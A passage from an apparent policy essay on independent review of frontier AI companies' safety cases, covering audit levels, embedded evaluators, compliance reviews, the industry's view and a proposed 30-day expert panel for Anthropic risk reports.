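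They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is probably between levels 2 and 3. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

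The labels would help readers, since "independently reviewed" can currently mean anything from reading one document to spending months inside the company. However, the levels mainly measure how well auditors could detect that a company was careless or lying. The designers of Castle Bravo were honest but still left a reaction out of their calculations. A level 4 audit could confirm every fact in a safety case that rests on a wrong theory of how models behave. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods would remain at level 3. A high level makes the evidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't reduce *P*(¬*A*), the chance in Ord's formula that the argument is unsound, to the same extent.

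Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get the auditing work. That gives them a reason to favour more auditing, though the paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to evaluators will create meaningful oversight. Even supporters think this depends on what happens to the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo, which OpenAI later chose as one of its four assessors, warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

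### Compliance reviews and the industry's view

Homewood and colleagues propose a more modest review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewers would turn each vague promise into items they can check. If a company promised to keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, they might ask whether it has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

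They favour having one of the Big Four accounting firms lead the review, with AI specialists working under it. The accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR have the opposite problem. A company could start with a small review based only on documents such as board minutes and organisation charts.

Auditors could start making such checks without waiting for better science. But a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would control the risk. Controlling speculative catastrophic risks depends mostly on adequacy. As far as anyone knows, Brookhaven followed its procedures in 1999, and the problem was the margin its panel considered comfortable.

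The proposal is also lenient about what follows a bad result. A company could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the most thorough package Homewood and colleagues suggest uses the middle option, and the company could choose which findings it agrees with. This leniency may persuade companies to try a first review, but it would not restrain one determined to go ahead.

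The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, prefers to leave more to the companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement. In its account, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the information necessary. It also describes a review in which assessors check the whole chain of reasoning from test results to a safety claim for errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

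The Forum has good reasons for some of this. A developer's own staff know its systems best, and every additional outsider with access could leak information. But a developer that controls the timing and depth of a review can avoid the questions it would answer badly. The American pathogen panel had the same weakness, since it saw only the projects the funder chose to refer. Anthropic's embedded team already goes beyond what the Forum described in 2025.

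### A panel for one risk report

Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review DeepMind's short argument once. If Anthropic published a risk report and wanted an outside verdict within the 30 days its policy allows, the same amount of work would require four full-time reviewers. A report with three arguments of that difficulty would require twelve reviewers or more than 30 days, though good access would save some of the time Barrett's team spent reconstructing missing material.

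**Appointment.** Anthropic currently selects its reviewers, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves them. In this design, the trust would appoint four reviewers from a public list of people who meet the company's conflict-of-interest rules. It would draw two at random and choose the other two from those on the list who had publicly doubted the company's safety claims. Anthropic could object to a reviewer only for a conflict of interest or a security risk, and would pay the trust a fixed fee before work began. The trust is part of Anthropic's structure, so it would be better for a regulator to appoint the reviewers if one had the expertise.

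**The case against.** The two doubters would write the counter-case while the other two checked the evidence.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Each reviewer reads the report alone and writes down concerns before any discussion |
| 6–18 | Two reviewers check the evidence and interview staff, and the two doubters build the counter-case |
| 19–24 | Anthropic answers the counter-case in writing and corrects factual errors |
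| 25–30 | The panel votes, writes its verdict and publishes it |

The panel would judge whether the argument justified the company's decisions at the time, using a definition of severe harm and a limit on its probability, both fixed before the review. It would rate the argument separately from the conclusion, so a bad argument would still get a poor rating if the model turned out to be harmless.

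**Publication.** On day 30 the public would get the verdict, the counter-case, Anthropic's reply, the votes and any signed dissents. Anthropic could remove only the kinds of information both sides agreed on in advance. The panel would mark each deletion that affected its conclusions and list every request Anthropic refused. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

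The panel would also name the changes that would invalidate its verdict, such as a much more capable model, weaker monitoring or wider access to the company's systems. Otherwise people might keep citing the verdict after the system had changed.

In May 2026, METR came close to rejecting the argument based on the employee survey. METR (2026) promised another review if Anthropic's published corrections affected its opinions. Publishing corrections and reviewing them is a good way to repair an argument, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already in wide use.

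The panel would need two kinds of rejection, one for an inadequate argument and one for excessive risk. If the argument was inadequate but the risk looked acceptable, existing uses could continue, but Anthropic could not release the model more widely, give it more freedom inside the company or start using a more capable successor until it had fixed the argument. Anthropic would have 30 days to revise the report, and the panel would have two weeks to check the revision. If the panel found that the risk was above the limit, Anthropic would also have to restrict or stop the existing uses.

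The chief executive could overrule either verdict only by publishing the reasons and getting approval from both the board and the trust. Anthropic already requires both approvals for some risk reports, so this would extend an existing rule.

A company that adopted this design alone would lose about six weeks to its rivals whenever it failed the first review and passed the second. A company that was well ahead could tolerate that delay, but in a close race the chief executive would be under heavy pressure to overrule the panel. A law that applied the same procedure to every leading developer would remove much of that pressure, at least within the countries that passed it.
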